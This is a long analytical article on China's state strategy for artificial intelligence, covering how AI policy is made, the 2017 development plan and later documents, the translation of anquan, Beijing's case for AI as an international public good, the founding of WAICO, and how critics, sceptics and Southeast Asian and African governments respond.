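# China's State Strategy for Artificial Intelligence: Security, Schools, Exports and Global Rules

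## How China makes AI policy, and the main documents since 2017

The Chinese Communist Party and government try to develop artificial intelligence (AI), spread its use and keep control of it through plans, regulations, spending programmes and diplomatic proposals. This strategy became a national programme in July 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Since then, Chinese authorities have added rules for algorithms and chatbots, a programme to spread AI across the economy, AI lessons in schools and, in July 2026, an international organisation based in Shanghai.

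How much a Chinese policy document matters depends on who issued it and whether any official's career depends on the result. Most of these documents are neither statutes nor mere slogans, though readers used to another legal system can easily mistake them for either.

### From the Party leadership to the provinces

Decisions start in the Communist Party. Its Politburo has 24 members. Seven of them, led by Xi Jinping, form the Standing Committee, which holds the most power for most of the year, according to a glossary of Chinese politics by the climate news site Carbon Brief. Li Qiang, second in the Party, runs the State Council as premier. The National People's Congress, a legislature of nearly 3,000 deputies that critics call a rubber stamp, passes laws and approves the five-year plans.

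Party commissions, which are small groups of senior leaders, each oversee one field such as cyberspace or science, and a ministry may double as a commission's office. A researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, mapped this arrangement in mid-2026. According to Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, the State Council issued both of the major AI development plans, in 2017 and 2025, while ministries and agencies put out nearly all of the regulations. The leaders above them give direction and approval but seldom deal with the detail. Seven bodies do most of the work, and Sheehan describes the roles of all but the education ministry:

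- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, coordinates AI policy among the ministries. The leadership apparently gave it this job after ChatGPT appeared, without announcing it, and Sheehan could not establish how the coordination works or how well.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, writes and enforces most of the binding rules on algorithms and AI models, including compulsory registration and testing before release.
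- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology looks after industrial uses of AI and the technical standards and testing that go with them.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology advises the leadership on the long-term course of the technology and funds large research projects.
- The Ministry of Commerce handles export controls.
- The Ministry of Education sets what schools teach about AI.
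- The Ministry of Foreign Affairs conducts AI diplomacy, through its Department of Arms Control.

The events of 2025 show how Party leaders' instructions become policy. At a Politburo study session on AI, Xi called for support through tax policy, government procurement and AI education at every stage of schooling, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Leaders in Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong provinces held special meetings to implement his directives. Such public declarations of loyalty are called *biaotai*, according to Lingua Sinica, which follows Chinese political language. Zhejiang's Party secretary promised a new computing power system, and the CAC and several ministries published a work programme on digital skills. In August the State Council issued its "AI+" opinions on the use of AI across the economy.

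Provinces compete to be seen carrying out such instructions, and they overshoot. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments from a Stanford translation project, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium describes local governments racing to build data centres to meet regional targets, often without regard to the local grid or actual demand. The central leadership had set off this race, but in 2025 it was trying to slow it. Xi complained in July about provinces pursuing AI, computing power and electric vehicles, asking, "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke*, 2025). Six weeks later an NDRC official, Zhang Kailin, told reporters that the government would "resolutely avoid disorderly competition", as Fortune (2025) reported.

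In response, the legislature adopted the National Development Planning Law on 12 March 2026, which turns the established practice of five-year planning into statute, according to Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026). Zhou Guangquan, a senior member of the legislature's law committee, argues that the law places local and sectoral plans strictly below the national one and will curb arbitrary local deviations, as summarised in China Policy's *Two Sessions*. Zhou belongs to the institution that passed the law, and it is too early to test his claim. National plans still need local and ministerial ones to carry them out. The framework in use since 2018 runs from national to provincial to city and county plans, and China Policy notes that agencies are to expand each sector's national targets into detailed plans of their own.

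Binding rules often begin differently, with a public worry. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) traced the rules on deepfakes to face-swap videos that caught the Chinese public's attention. Between 2017 and 2020, regulators tried stopgap measures and asked policy analysts and technical bodies close to the government to explore ways of regulating. The CAC did not issue its regulation until 2022. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, sees this as a deliberate method in which officials let firms go ahead and step in quickly once a concrete risk emerges. She concedes that the sudden swings can frighten investors.

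### Kinds of document, and what a target binds

Under Chinese law, legislation consists of laws passed by the National People's Congress or its standing committee, regulations from the State Council, and rules from ministries and local governments. Everything else that officials issue to the public under their powers falls into a much larger class of "regulatory documents", also called "red-headed" documents after their letterhead. Horsley reports in *China's central government seeks to rein in regulatory documents* that, by a conservative estimate, there are millions of them.

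Horsley writes that people generally consider regulatory documents binding, while Climate Policy Radar, a database of climate laws, holds that notices, decisions and opinions lack the force of law. Both can be right, because officials have to act on such a document and companies feel the effect, even though it did not go through the procedure for making law. A citizen who challenges an official's action in court may also ask the judges to check whether the document behind it was lawful.

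| Document | Usual issuer | How binding | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress | Fully | National Development Planning Law, 2026 |
| Regulations; rules, often under the title "provisions" or "measures" | State Council; ministries and the CAC | Legally binding within their field | Deepfake rules, 2022 |
| Plan | State Council; for the five-year plan, the legislature approves | Directs officials; a few targets may be binding | New Generation AI Development Plan, 2017 |
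| Opinions | State Council or a ministry | Direct officials, who choose the means | AI+ opinions, 2025 |
| Action plan | Often a ministry | Assigns tasks and measures for a few years | Industry ministry's plan for 2018–2020 |
| Notice | Any authority | Passes on an instruction or another document | The notice that carried the 2017 plan |
| Draft for comment | Any authority | Not at all | Draft planning law, spring 2025 |

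A draft is still worth reading because it shows what officials intend. The legislature released a draft of the planning law for comment in late April 2025, according to Trivium China's *China introducing law to formalize five-year planning process* (2025), and adopted the law less than a year later.

Policy documents also vary in how clearly they are worded, despite their reputation for vagueness. In *Ambiguity and Clarity in China's Adaptive Policy Communication*, Ang (2023) used automated text analysis to sort 4,923 directives that the State Council and the Party's Central Office issued between 1978 and 2017. Ang looked for words that leave room to experiment ("grey"), clearly endorse ("black") or clearly forbid ("red"). Of the directives, 23 per cent were grey, 20 per cent black and 14 per cent red; the rest were routine. Only 5 per cent of laws and regulations were grey, compared with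 37 per cent of documents in the category that includes opinions. "New industries", a subject that includes AI, had the highest grey share, at 59 per cent. That figure is based on 22 documents, all issued before ChatGPT, so it is better evidence of how Beijing treats an industry it does not yet understand than of how it treats AI today.

Numerical targets need the same care. In 2011 the State Council capped the country's yearly water use at 670 billion cubic metres. Officials then divided the cap into quotas by region, industry and product, and made compliance part of local officials' evaluations, with punishment for violations. These steps made the target enforceable, and most AI targets have not visibly gone through them. The AI+ opinions, for instance, set a 70 per cent "penetration rate" for smart devices and AI agents by 2027, but the USSC, an Australian research centre, found no guidance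 on how to measure it, so it would be hard to punish local officials for missing it.

Officials pursue such figures all the same. Ahrens (2013), in *China's Industrial Policymaking Process*, observed that the real check on how a ministry carries out policy comes when its head is up for promotion. Officials can therefore read a target as a sign of what their superiors will reward, and of where money and permissions are likely to flow. Even the five-year plan works largely in this way. Eight of the 20 quantified indicators in the current plan, for 2026 to 2030, are binding, according to Awan (2026), in *China approves 2026–2030 blueprint to drive next phase of modernization*. The English text of WKO's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* describes the plan as setting out "the strategic intentions of the state".

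### The 2017 plan

The State Council completed the New Generation AI Development Plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan describes China as second in the world for scientific papers and patents in AI, but lacking major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It sets out three steps.

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of 2017 called for China to match the most advanced countries in AI by 2020, with a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan and related industries worth more than 1 trillion. By 2025 China was to achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory and lead the world in some technologies and applications, with the core industry above 400 billion yuan and related industries above 5 trillion. By 2030 it was to become "the world's primary AI innovation center", with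 a core industry above 1 trillion yuan and related industries above 10 trillion. If each minimum were just met, the core industry would grow by about 22 per cent a year from 2020 to 2025 and 20 per cent a year from 2025 to 2030, while related industries would grow by 38 per cent a year and then 15 per cent. The plan evidently assumed that the surge before 2025 would come from other industries adopting AI. It also called for ethical norms and regulations in some areas by 2020, the beginnings of a legal framework and a capacity for security assessment by 2025, and a fuller body of law by 2030.

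The 2017 plan called for the state to guide and the market to dominate, with companies choosing the technical routes. Beyond industry, it provided for AI courses in primary and secondary schools, closer exchange between civilian and military research, Chinese leadership in international standards, joint research centres in countries along the Belt and Road (China's overseas infrastructure programme) and support for new international AI organisations. Most of what Beijing did in 2025 and 2026 therefore has some precedent in the 2017 text, and the USSC reads the recent documents as a continuation of the same roadmap. That reading has some merit, but the plan was broad enough that almost any later AI policy could be presented as following from it. The continuity is therefore poor evidence that officials had worked out the later steps in advance.

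An office inside the science ministry was responsible for carrying out the plan, with annual and mid-term assessments. The section on implementation contains no penalty for missing a goal. Other ministries added detail. The industry ministry, for example, soon issued a three-year action plan, available in English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), with more concrete measures of progress.

### Later documents and the World AI Conference

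Among the documents that followed, these recur most often:

- December 2017: Three-Year Action Plan for the AI industry, 2018–2020 (industry ministry)
- September 2021: Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence (an expert committee of the science ministry)
- 2022: rules on recommendation algorithms and on deepfakes (CAC) come into being
- July 2023: Interim Measures for generative AI services (CAC and other agencies)
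- October 2023: Global AI Governance Initiative (Xi Jinping)
- July 2024: Decision of the Third Plenum (Party Central Committee)
- September 2024: AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 (TC260, a standards committee under the CAC)
- 26 July 2025: Global AI Governance Action Plan
- 26 August 2025: AI+ opinions (State Council)
- September 2025: AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (TC260 and the cybersecurity centre CNCERT)
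- 12 March 2026: National Development Planning Law and 15th Five-Year Plan (National People's Congress)
- 16 July 2026: founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO)

Much of the diplomacy on this list was announced around the World AI Conference (WAIC), an annual trade fair and political event in Shanghai. At the July 2025 conference, Li Qiang proposed WAICO, an organisation with states as members, and the government released the Global AI Governance Action Plan. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes how the launch of WAICO coincided with the following year's conference, where the Chinese company Moonshot AI was showing its new model Kimi K3.

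### One word for safety and security

A key word in many of these documents is *anquan* (安全), which covers both safety, meaning protection from accidents, and security, meaning protection from deliberate harm. Translators into English have to choose between the two. In the Party's official English version of the Third Plenum decision of July 2024, a five-yearly statement of Party economic and social policy, one clause reads "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, gives a translation closer to the Chinese: "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." The choice of word matters because an AI safety system suggests testing whether a powerful model might cause a disaster or escape human control, while an AI security system could just as well mean defending networks against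 hackers or stopping chatbots from spreading subversive ideas.

Sheehan reads *anquan* as "safety" in this clause because it appears in a passage on public safety, after food and drug safety and biological hazards, while the Party dealt with content from generative AI in a separate section. This is a good argument about one sentence, but it does not apply to every use of the word. China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, examined standards on generative AI that the authorities released in March 2025, also in the name of *anquan*. The standards require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and guard against 31 kinds of risk. Violations of "core socialist values" come first on the list of risks, so *anquan* clearly includes political control there.

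Translations can be inconsistent even within a single text. DigiChina's version of the 2017 plan says AI development should be "safe, reliable, and controllable" in one passage and "secure and controllable" in another. The English edition of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* uses "safety" in its title but lists equal emphasis on "development and security" among its first principles. Some analysts write "safety/security" when the context doesn't show which is meant. Knowing which agency issued a document is less help in telling the meanings apart than it once was. The CAC long concentrated on political content, but the framework that bodies under it published in 2025 also covers AI-assisted cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI.

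## The Chinese government's own case

The Chinese government makes its case for how the world should develop and govern AI in four texts, all written mainly for readers abroad. Xi announced the first, the Global AI Governance Initiative, at a Belt and Road forum on 18 October 2023. China submitted it again to a UN science commission two years later (China, 2025), so it is still the official position. The second, the thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan, came out at WAIC in July 2025. The third is a white paper on global governance, with a few passages on AI, which the State Council's information office published in June 2026. The fourth is Xi's opening speech at WAIC on 17 July 2026. None of the four is a treaty, and they commit China only in that other governments can cite them to Chinese diplomats.

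Most of this writing lists principles and leaves the reasoning to the reader. Put as an argument, it runs roughly like this:

1. AI drives economic growth, so countries without it will fall behind.
2. A few countries and companies hold most of the computing power, models and expertise.
3. Export controls and closed groups of rich states widen the gap.
4. All countries have an equal right to develop and use AI.
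5. AI also brings dangers that cross borders.
6. Therefore countries should treat AI as an international public good and govern it together through the UN, with equal weight on development and *anquan*, and with humans in control.

On growth, Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, ranked AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The figures offered are domestic. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) puts China's core AI industries at over 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, three times the 2017 plan's target for that year, if both figures count the same businesses. But the size of the AI industry does not show that the rest of the economy is growing faster, which is what the argument depends on.

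The fullest scholarly version of the claim about unequal access comes from Fudan University in Shanghai. Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, describes an "intelligence divide" and warns that developing countries may continue to supply data, buy products and follow others' rules, unable to progress to building models or setting standards.

Officials are most heated about export controls. *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), the State Council Information Office's white paper, complains that "some countries" build "small yards with high walls" and stretch the idea of national security to hold back others' progress. The passage does not name the United States, but the phrase is a mocking reference to Washington's own "small yard, high fence". The best-known American controls target China, and the official texts mostly don't explain why a third country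 should mind them. Yao does, writing that export controls, technology alliances and diverging standards may narrow the choices of smaller countries, raise the cost of working across borders and make public goods harder to provide. None of the four official texts contains an estimate of these effects.

The argument depends mainly on the equal right to AI, because unequal access does not by itself show that anybody has a duty to share. Chinese officials derive the right from sovereign equality, which the information office calls the first principle of the UN Charter. In its English text, the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs extends the right to every country, whatever its size, strength or "social system". The phrase "social system" matters to a one-party state because it rules out a group that only democracies may join.

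### AI as an international public good

In economics, a public good, such as street lighting, is something that its provider cannot stop anyone from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. An open-weight model comes fairly close, since anyone can download it and a copy costs almost nothing. Computing power is not a public good, because a chip running one customer's job is unavailable to others and its owner can refuse access.

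Chinese officials use the term "public goods" more loosely, for almost anything useful that a state provides to others. In the white paper, the information office applies it to climate pledges, medical teams, a biodiversity fund and AI. It even counts the Global Governance Initiative, a set of diplomatic principles, as a public good that China has contributed.

The official wording on whether AI is an international public good has also shifted. In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo that AI "can be" one, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The Chinese text of the Action Plan that July still had "can also be", as shown in a bilingual version from Sinocism, a newsletter on China. The official English version, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), states that AI is one.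 By July 2026, officials were quoting Xi as saying that AI "should be" one, according to Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026). Both "can be" and "should be" allow that AI is not yet a public good, so foreigners who read only the English Action Plan saw a stronger claim than the one in the Chinese text.

An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, draws two further distinctions. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who has lectured to the Politburo, and colleagues had earlier argued that AI *safety* is a global public good, meaning that everyone gains when somebody reduces the dangers. Xi, by contrast, was talking about the benefits of AI. This distinction is well supported, since the passage in Xi's remarks is about building up technology in the Global South. The contributor also notes that Xi said "international" rather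 than "global", and offers the cynical reading that countries which work with China will get a good deal. The adjective is weak evidence for that. The information office also uses "international public goods" for its climate and health work, so it looks like a stock phrase.

Calling AI an international public good commits China mainly to openness and to helping other countries. The Initiative says countries should make AI technologies available on open-source terms. The Action Plan says the leading AI countries, which plainly include China, should help others with infrastructure, joint laboratories, training and datasets. The strongest version is in the *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), the AI+ opinions, a domestic document that Chinese officials have to act on. It instructs them to treat AI as an international public good and to push for open-source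 technology.

The limits are harder to find. The Action Plan provides for the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology but contains no test of what counts as sensitive. No text specifies which models Chinese companies should release, or for how long. The funding is also vague. Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) describes the white paper as a balancing act between global ambition and financial restraint. The AI passage fits that description. The information office names no sum for AI, although elsewhere in the white paper it cites a biodiversity fund of 1.5 billion yuan and 110 million US dollars for women's programmes. A month later Xi added some measurable promises, including 5,000 training places over five years.

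### Rules made by states, through the UN

The Initiative commits China to supporting discussions "within the United Nations framework" on an international institution to govern AI. The Action Plan describes the UN as the "main channel" and explicitly supports two new UN bodies, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. China then founded WAICO outside the UN, as an independent organisation guided by the purposes of the UN Charter, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi named support for the UN's primary role as one of WAICO's three purposes, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026). The two positions are compatible on paper, but the texts leave open which body would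 prevail if the UN and WAICO disagreed.

The Initiative welcomes companies, research institutes, civil organisations and individuals as well as states, and the last of the Action Plan's thirteen points is headed "multi-stakeholder". Under that point, participants can hold dialogues, exchange experience and build platforms, but nothing in the texts gives a company or a campaign group a vote.

Perhaps the Initiative's most concrete promise is that anyone supplying AI to another country should respect its sovereignty and strictly follow its laws. The Chinese original, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *全球人工智能治理倡议*, also calls on suppliers to accept that country's legal jurisdiction, a clause missing from the English version. Taken literally, this clause would let a foreign regulator or court hold a Chinese AI company to account. It is less clear how it would apply to a downloaded open-weight model.

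The same passage rejects using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs. The Chinese text objects to exploiting an *advantage* in AI technology for these ends, a wording aimed more directly at whichever country is ahead. In his speech, Xi extends the idea to culture, saying that AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations or the distinctiveness of different countries' cultures. He wants "humanity's common values" to shape AI, and the Initiative lists democracy and freedom among them. Neither text specifies who decides what these words require of a chatbot, but the emphasis on sovereignty suggests that each government would decide for its own country.

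### Development, *anquan* and human control

The Initiative calls for "equal emphasis on development and security" (the Chinese word for "security" here is *anquan*). In practice, this means a government should neither hold back AI until it is safe nor spread it without safeguards. The Initiative's safeguards are testing and assessment by level of risk, privacy protection, ethical review, and AI that people can explain, monitor and trace.

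The balance has shifted since then, at least in the space given to each side. About half of the Initiative's eleven proposals concern risks, bias, privacy and ethics. In the Action Plan, only one of the thirteen points, the tenth, is devoted to AI safety. Most of the others concern infrastructure, data, industry and the spread of AI, though some include safeguards. The order of a list is weak evidence of priorities, but the shift fits Yao's observation that capacity-building and access have become more prominent on the international agenda.

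Three of the texts address human control, and each sets a different duty. The Initiative requires research and development organisations to ensure that AI always remains under human control. The white paper says that weapon systems must remain under human control at all times and that countries should prevent an AI arms race. Xi's speech makes governments responsible for control through laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and says they must keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control". The Chinese leadership has therefore said publicly that losing control of AI is a real danger. However, the texts do not specify whether a human must approve each important action or only be able to stop the system. They also set no level of capability at which developers would have to halt, and they do not provide for international inspection.

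Immediately after the passage on control, Xi called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. The two demands are consistent if danger justifies testing and monitoring a technology but not denying it to others. But a government that restricts exports will usually say it is preventing misuse, which Xi also wants to do. The texts contain no criteria for distinguishing a legitimate restriction from one that overstretches national security.

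### Chips and schools

At the April 2025 Politburo session, Xi called for AI education, self-reliance, and mastery of high-end chips and foundational software, and then described AI as an international public good. The domestic goals can be read as supporting the international one, because a country whose suppliers can cut off its chips gains little from an equal right to develop AI and cannot confidently promise AI to others. On this reasoning, self-reliance protects China's own access and makes it a more dependable supplier.

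Industry and schools fit into this case in a similar way. In DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, one contributor argues that Beijing's emphasis on spreading technology explains why, after ChatGPT, it tried to make computing power and data more accessible nationwide instead of concentrating resources on a few chosen companies. The AI+ opinions extend this approach abroad by making global cooperation the last of six fields in which officials are to spread AI, after science, industry, consumption, public welfare and governance. Schools train the people needed for this work, and the State Council encourages universities to give course credit for contributions to open-source projects, so students' coursework can end up in software that anyone in the world may use.

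In the Politburo remarks, Xi spoke of winning "superiority" in AI and grasping the initiative in its governance. Fifteen months later, in Shanghai, he said that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country". The two statements are in tension but do not contradict each other, because a country can try to lead a field and also share what it makes. However, China's offer to other countries depends on its willingness to keep sharing once it is ahead.

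### The charge of self-interest

An obvious objection is that China gains from all this. Open models win users for Chinese companies, looser export controls would bring in chips, and a body in Shanghai adds to Beijing's influence. In the white paper, the information office begins to answer this objection by arguing that a country serves itself better when what it wants also suits everyone else. On this view, China's gain is not a problem as long as others gain too.

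China's proposals can be fair even if they serve its own interests, and a poor country that needs a model it can afford has reason to take one from a self-interested supplier. A country that downloads an open-weight model also keeps it if relations with Beijing sour. The central premises of China's case have support outside China. The UN General Assembly adopted the Chinese-backed resolution on AI capacity-building by consensus, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told a summit in New Delhi in 2026 that the future of AI "cannot be decided by a handful of countries" (United Nations, 2026).

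Guterres (2026) made the point again in *Technology that will shape the future of humanity*, a speech given in Shanghai on the same stage as Xi. He said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that "Every nation needs a seat at the table." The secretary-general also called WAICO the "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative and China's open-source strategy "an enormous global success". His endorsement is strong diplomatic support for a government accused of presenting its interests as principles.

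Guterres's remarks are friendly to WAICO and support the claims that access is unequal and that every state should have a say, but they do not support everything that Chinese state media have drawn from them. Xinhua's report on the founding of WAICO quoted his line about the seat but left out the next sentence, in which he said that the table "has now been built" through the UN's own Global Dialogue, which had met in Geneva that month. Guterres also said that human rights must be protected, a subject that Xi's speech does not mention.

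## What critics, sceptics and developing countries say

Few outsiders dispute Beijing's premise that a handful of countries hold most of the world's AI, but there is disagreement about what the Chinese government is doing in response. Human rights advocates and some scholars think it is building a rival international order in which state control of information becomes normal. Several analysts of China's economy and diplomacy see a smaller effort, consisting mostly of announcements, hype and companies looking for customers. Governments in Southeast Asia and Africa tend to act as if they can take technology from both China and the United States without accepting either country's doctrine.

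### A rival order

*China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, begins with the history of the internet. American diplomats promoted a deregulated network in which information crossed borders freely and companies and civil society helped govern. Beijing distrusted this arrangement from the 1990s on but had to accept it. At home it built the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign content. Few other governments showed interest at first, but controls later spread. Iran and Russia restrict what people can see and do online, and so do two democracies, India and Indonesia, through internet shutdowns, content blocking and surveillance.

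In those years China exerted influence mainly by selling equipment. Under the Digital Silk Road, the digital part of the Belt and Road Initiative, Chinese companies exported 5G networks and facial recognition systems to Europe, Asia, Africa and Latin America, often at lower prices than Western competitors charged. Basu argues that these exports gave Beijing leverage over how countries use the technology and which standards they apply.

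With AI, on this account, China is also trying to shape principles. Exports and training add to its material power, while UN resolutions and new institutions lend legitimacy to a state-centred approach. Basu therefore expects Chinese diplomats to use WAICO to build common positions among its members and then take them to the UN. China and Zambia already co-chair a group there of eighty countries and UN entities on AI capacity-building. Chinese diplomats also face less opposition than before, because the Trump administration has cut the State Department's staff and budget for cyber diplomacy and has left the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet.

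Michael Caster, who heads the China programme of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, explains how an institution could have this effect without winning any votes. In *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from the Slovak institute CEIAS, he says such bodies shape what people accept as good practice over time by bringing governments together, training officials, coordinating research and setting technical standards. WAICO need not replace any existing organisation, because its members can get used to China's approach there and then argue for it in more important forums.

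Caster calls this a strategy of parallel institutions, which China combines with selective work inside the older ones. China prefers the parts of the UN's Global Digital Compact that leave decisions to governments, and is less keen on the Internet Governance Forum, where companies and campaigners also take part. The underlying worry about sovereignty is that if every government decides for itself what AI may say and whom it may be used to watch, international human rights law will do little to constrain any of them. Caster wants Europeans in particular to notice that Serbia is a founding member of WAICO.

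Basu Chandola of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, gives a more limited reading in *China’s WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, published in India's World. Chandola describes "selective shaping", in which China leaves much of AI governance alone and concentrates on standards, capacity-building and coalitions of developing countries, areas where it has an advantage. Chandola adds that, despite Beijing's talk of openness, China is open to the spread of its own technology abroad but keeps content controls and limits on data leaving the country in its home market.

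The history of the internet supports the rival-order argument less firmly than it first appears to. Basu concedes that online controls have spread mainly for domestic political reasons and, after a decade of Chinese and Russian cyber diplomacy, thinks developing countries are unlikely to adopt the whole state-controlled vision. Indian authorities, for example, shut down the internet without needing a Chinese example, and India has stayed out of WAICO. To establish cause, critics would have to show that officials changed a law, a standard or a vote after Chinese training or under Chinese influence, and neither Basu nor Caster offers such a case. Caster describes China's bid for leadership as "more aspirational than impactful" so far. But some of this reassurance is now out of date. Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed Beijing's new institutions, and two months later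 29 countries, most of them developing, signed WAICO's founding agreement.

The US government also wants to resist Chinese influence, though for different reasons. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration says that too many efforts by the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and other bodies have favoured burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, or have been influenced by Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The administration wants the State and Commerce departments to argue in these bodies for approaches that promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". It also proposes exporting complete packages of American hardware, models, software and standards to countries that join an American AI alliance.

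Caster wants more rules based on human rights, whereas the US administration sees much existing rule-making as part of the problem. According to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, which compares the American and Chinese action plans, the American plan also treats the countries it hopes to win over largely as potential customers or as obstacles to bring into line.

### Hype and ordinary business

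Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, is sceptical about the domestic half of the strategy. Shortly before the legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, Arcesati reviewed the AI+ programme in *China's next five-year bet on AI*. The programme's penetration target rises to 90 per cent in 2030 and to AI everywhere by 2035. Arcesati, too, treats such targets as signals, and is more critical of a "techno-solutionist" mindset. Chinese leaders have presented AI as an answer to an ageing population, weak consumer spending, climate change, crime and even protest.

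Arcesati questions whether the AI+ programme can work and how to measure its success. Very fast automation could put people out of work, and data centres need a lot of electricity and water. Rigid government agencies and state-owned enterprises may be slow to reorganise around the new tools. Local governments that are short of cash are still joining the programme, and many Chinese AI companies struggle to make a profit. Arcesati suggests measuring success by output per worker in each industry, because the number of installed robots does not show whether they were worth buying.

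This criticism concerns the expected economic returns. Arcesati does not dispute that the effort is real, and cites a Bloomberg report that Beijing plans up to 500 billion yuan in additional subsidies for chip companies.

Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, similarly suggests in the CEIAS collection that it may be a mistake to start by viewing WAICO chiefly as a maker of norms, because governance is only one of its purposes and its funding and projects are still largely unknown. On present evidence it looks like an "institutionalized container" for work that China already does with individual countries. Basu mentions two earlier projects that fit this reading, a China-BRICS centre for AI development that opened in Shanghai eighteen months before WAICO was founded and a joint AI centre with Laos. In July 2026 Xi promised more such projects, including further regional centres and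 an AI system for weather warnings.

Even as a container, WAICO may be useful to Beijing. Blablová expects it to bring China more partners, a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN and new openings for Chinese AI. Norms may then spread with the infrastructure and the models, without anyone formally agreeing to them. This sceptical view is quite close to Caster's, though they still differ on how much weight to give the institution itself and how much of the influence exists yet.

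Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis and the think tank Bruegel, grants in the same collection that China has a coherent strategy for open-weight models but doubts that the companies can afford it. American laboratories mostly sell access to closed models at premium prices. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba publish their weights, so any other company can run the same model and sell access to it. This attracts users quickly, especially those who care more about cost than small gains on a benchmark. But nobody can charge much extra for the model, including the company that paid to train it. Fierce competition at home, known as *neijuan* or "involution", reduces margins further. García Herrero notes that technology shares have fallen even as Chinese laboratories announced advances, and warns that the companies Beijing is relying on may run out of the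 money they need to keep competing.

Share prices reflect investors' expectations, which can be wrong. Low profits are also poor evidence of who is behind the open releases, since a government seeking influence abroad and young companies chasing market share would both tolerate losses. But if García Herrero is right about the economics, it is awkward for Beijing to present the models as an international public good, because they come largely from companies that may one day have to charge for them unless the state or another part of the business pays.

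### Taking from both sides

Many governments outside the two powers reject the idea that they must choose between them. In *Pragmatic pluralism*, a study from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) looked for this attitude in 327 official documents and press releases on AI from 2015 to 2024. Of these, 72 came from APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, 85 from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, 99 from the African Union and 71 from the G20. The researchers used a language model for the first sorting by theme, then checked the quotations, developed the themes by hand and mapped which themes each organisation stressed.

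All four organisations shared the same ten priorities, including education and skills, gender equality, climate policy and the digital economy, but they differed in their methods. To prevent biased algorithms, for example, APEC favoured supervised trials of new rules, ASEAN asked for safeguards when a system goes into use, and the G20 wanted training data from more languages and cultures. The researchers call this "pragmatic pluralism", meaning that governments start from their own problems and borrow whatever methods suit them.

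The ASEAN documents are cool in tone towards China. At their 2024 summit with China, the Southeast Asian governments "noted" Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and a Chinese plan for capacity-building. Turobov and colleagues read the verb as "acknowledgment without endorsement". In the same year, ASEAN agreed to work with the United States on compatible approaches to AI governance and with India on skills and infrastructure.

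The African Union wants to help write global AI rules. It has asked the European Union to share its experience of AI frameworks and works with UNESCO on training for African media. But its 2022 data policy framework describes data sovereignty as the view that a state should protect and control data generated in or passing through its internet infrastructure. This is close to Beijing's own language, though Turobov and colleagues explain it as a defence against "digital colonialism" and winner-takes-all markets. The framework is evidence that state-centred ideas have support within Africa, and Chinese diplomats can appeal to it.

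The study is less representative of developing countries than its summary suggests. It refers to a "global majority" with 62 per cent of the world's GDP, but that figure is APEC's share, and APEC includes both the United States and China. The documents also predate the rival groupings that Washington and Beijing launched. An organisation that works by consensus publishes only what all its members can accept, so a mild phrase such as "noted" may hide sharp differences between them. The findings are good evidence of how governments speak together in public, but much weaker evidence of what each of them buys or does.

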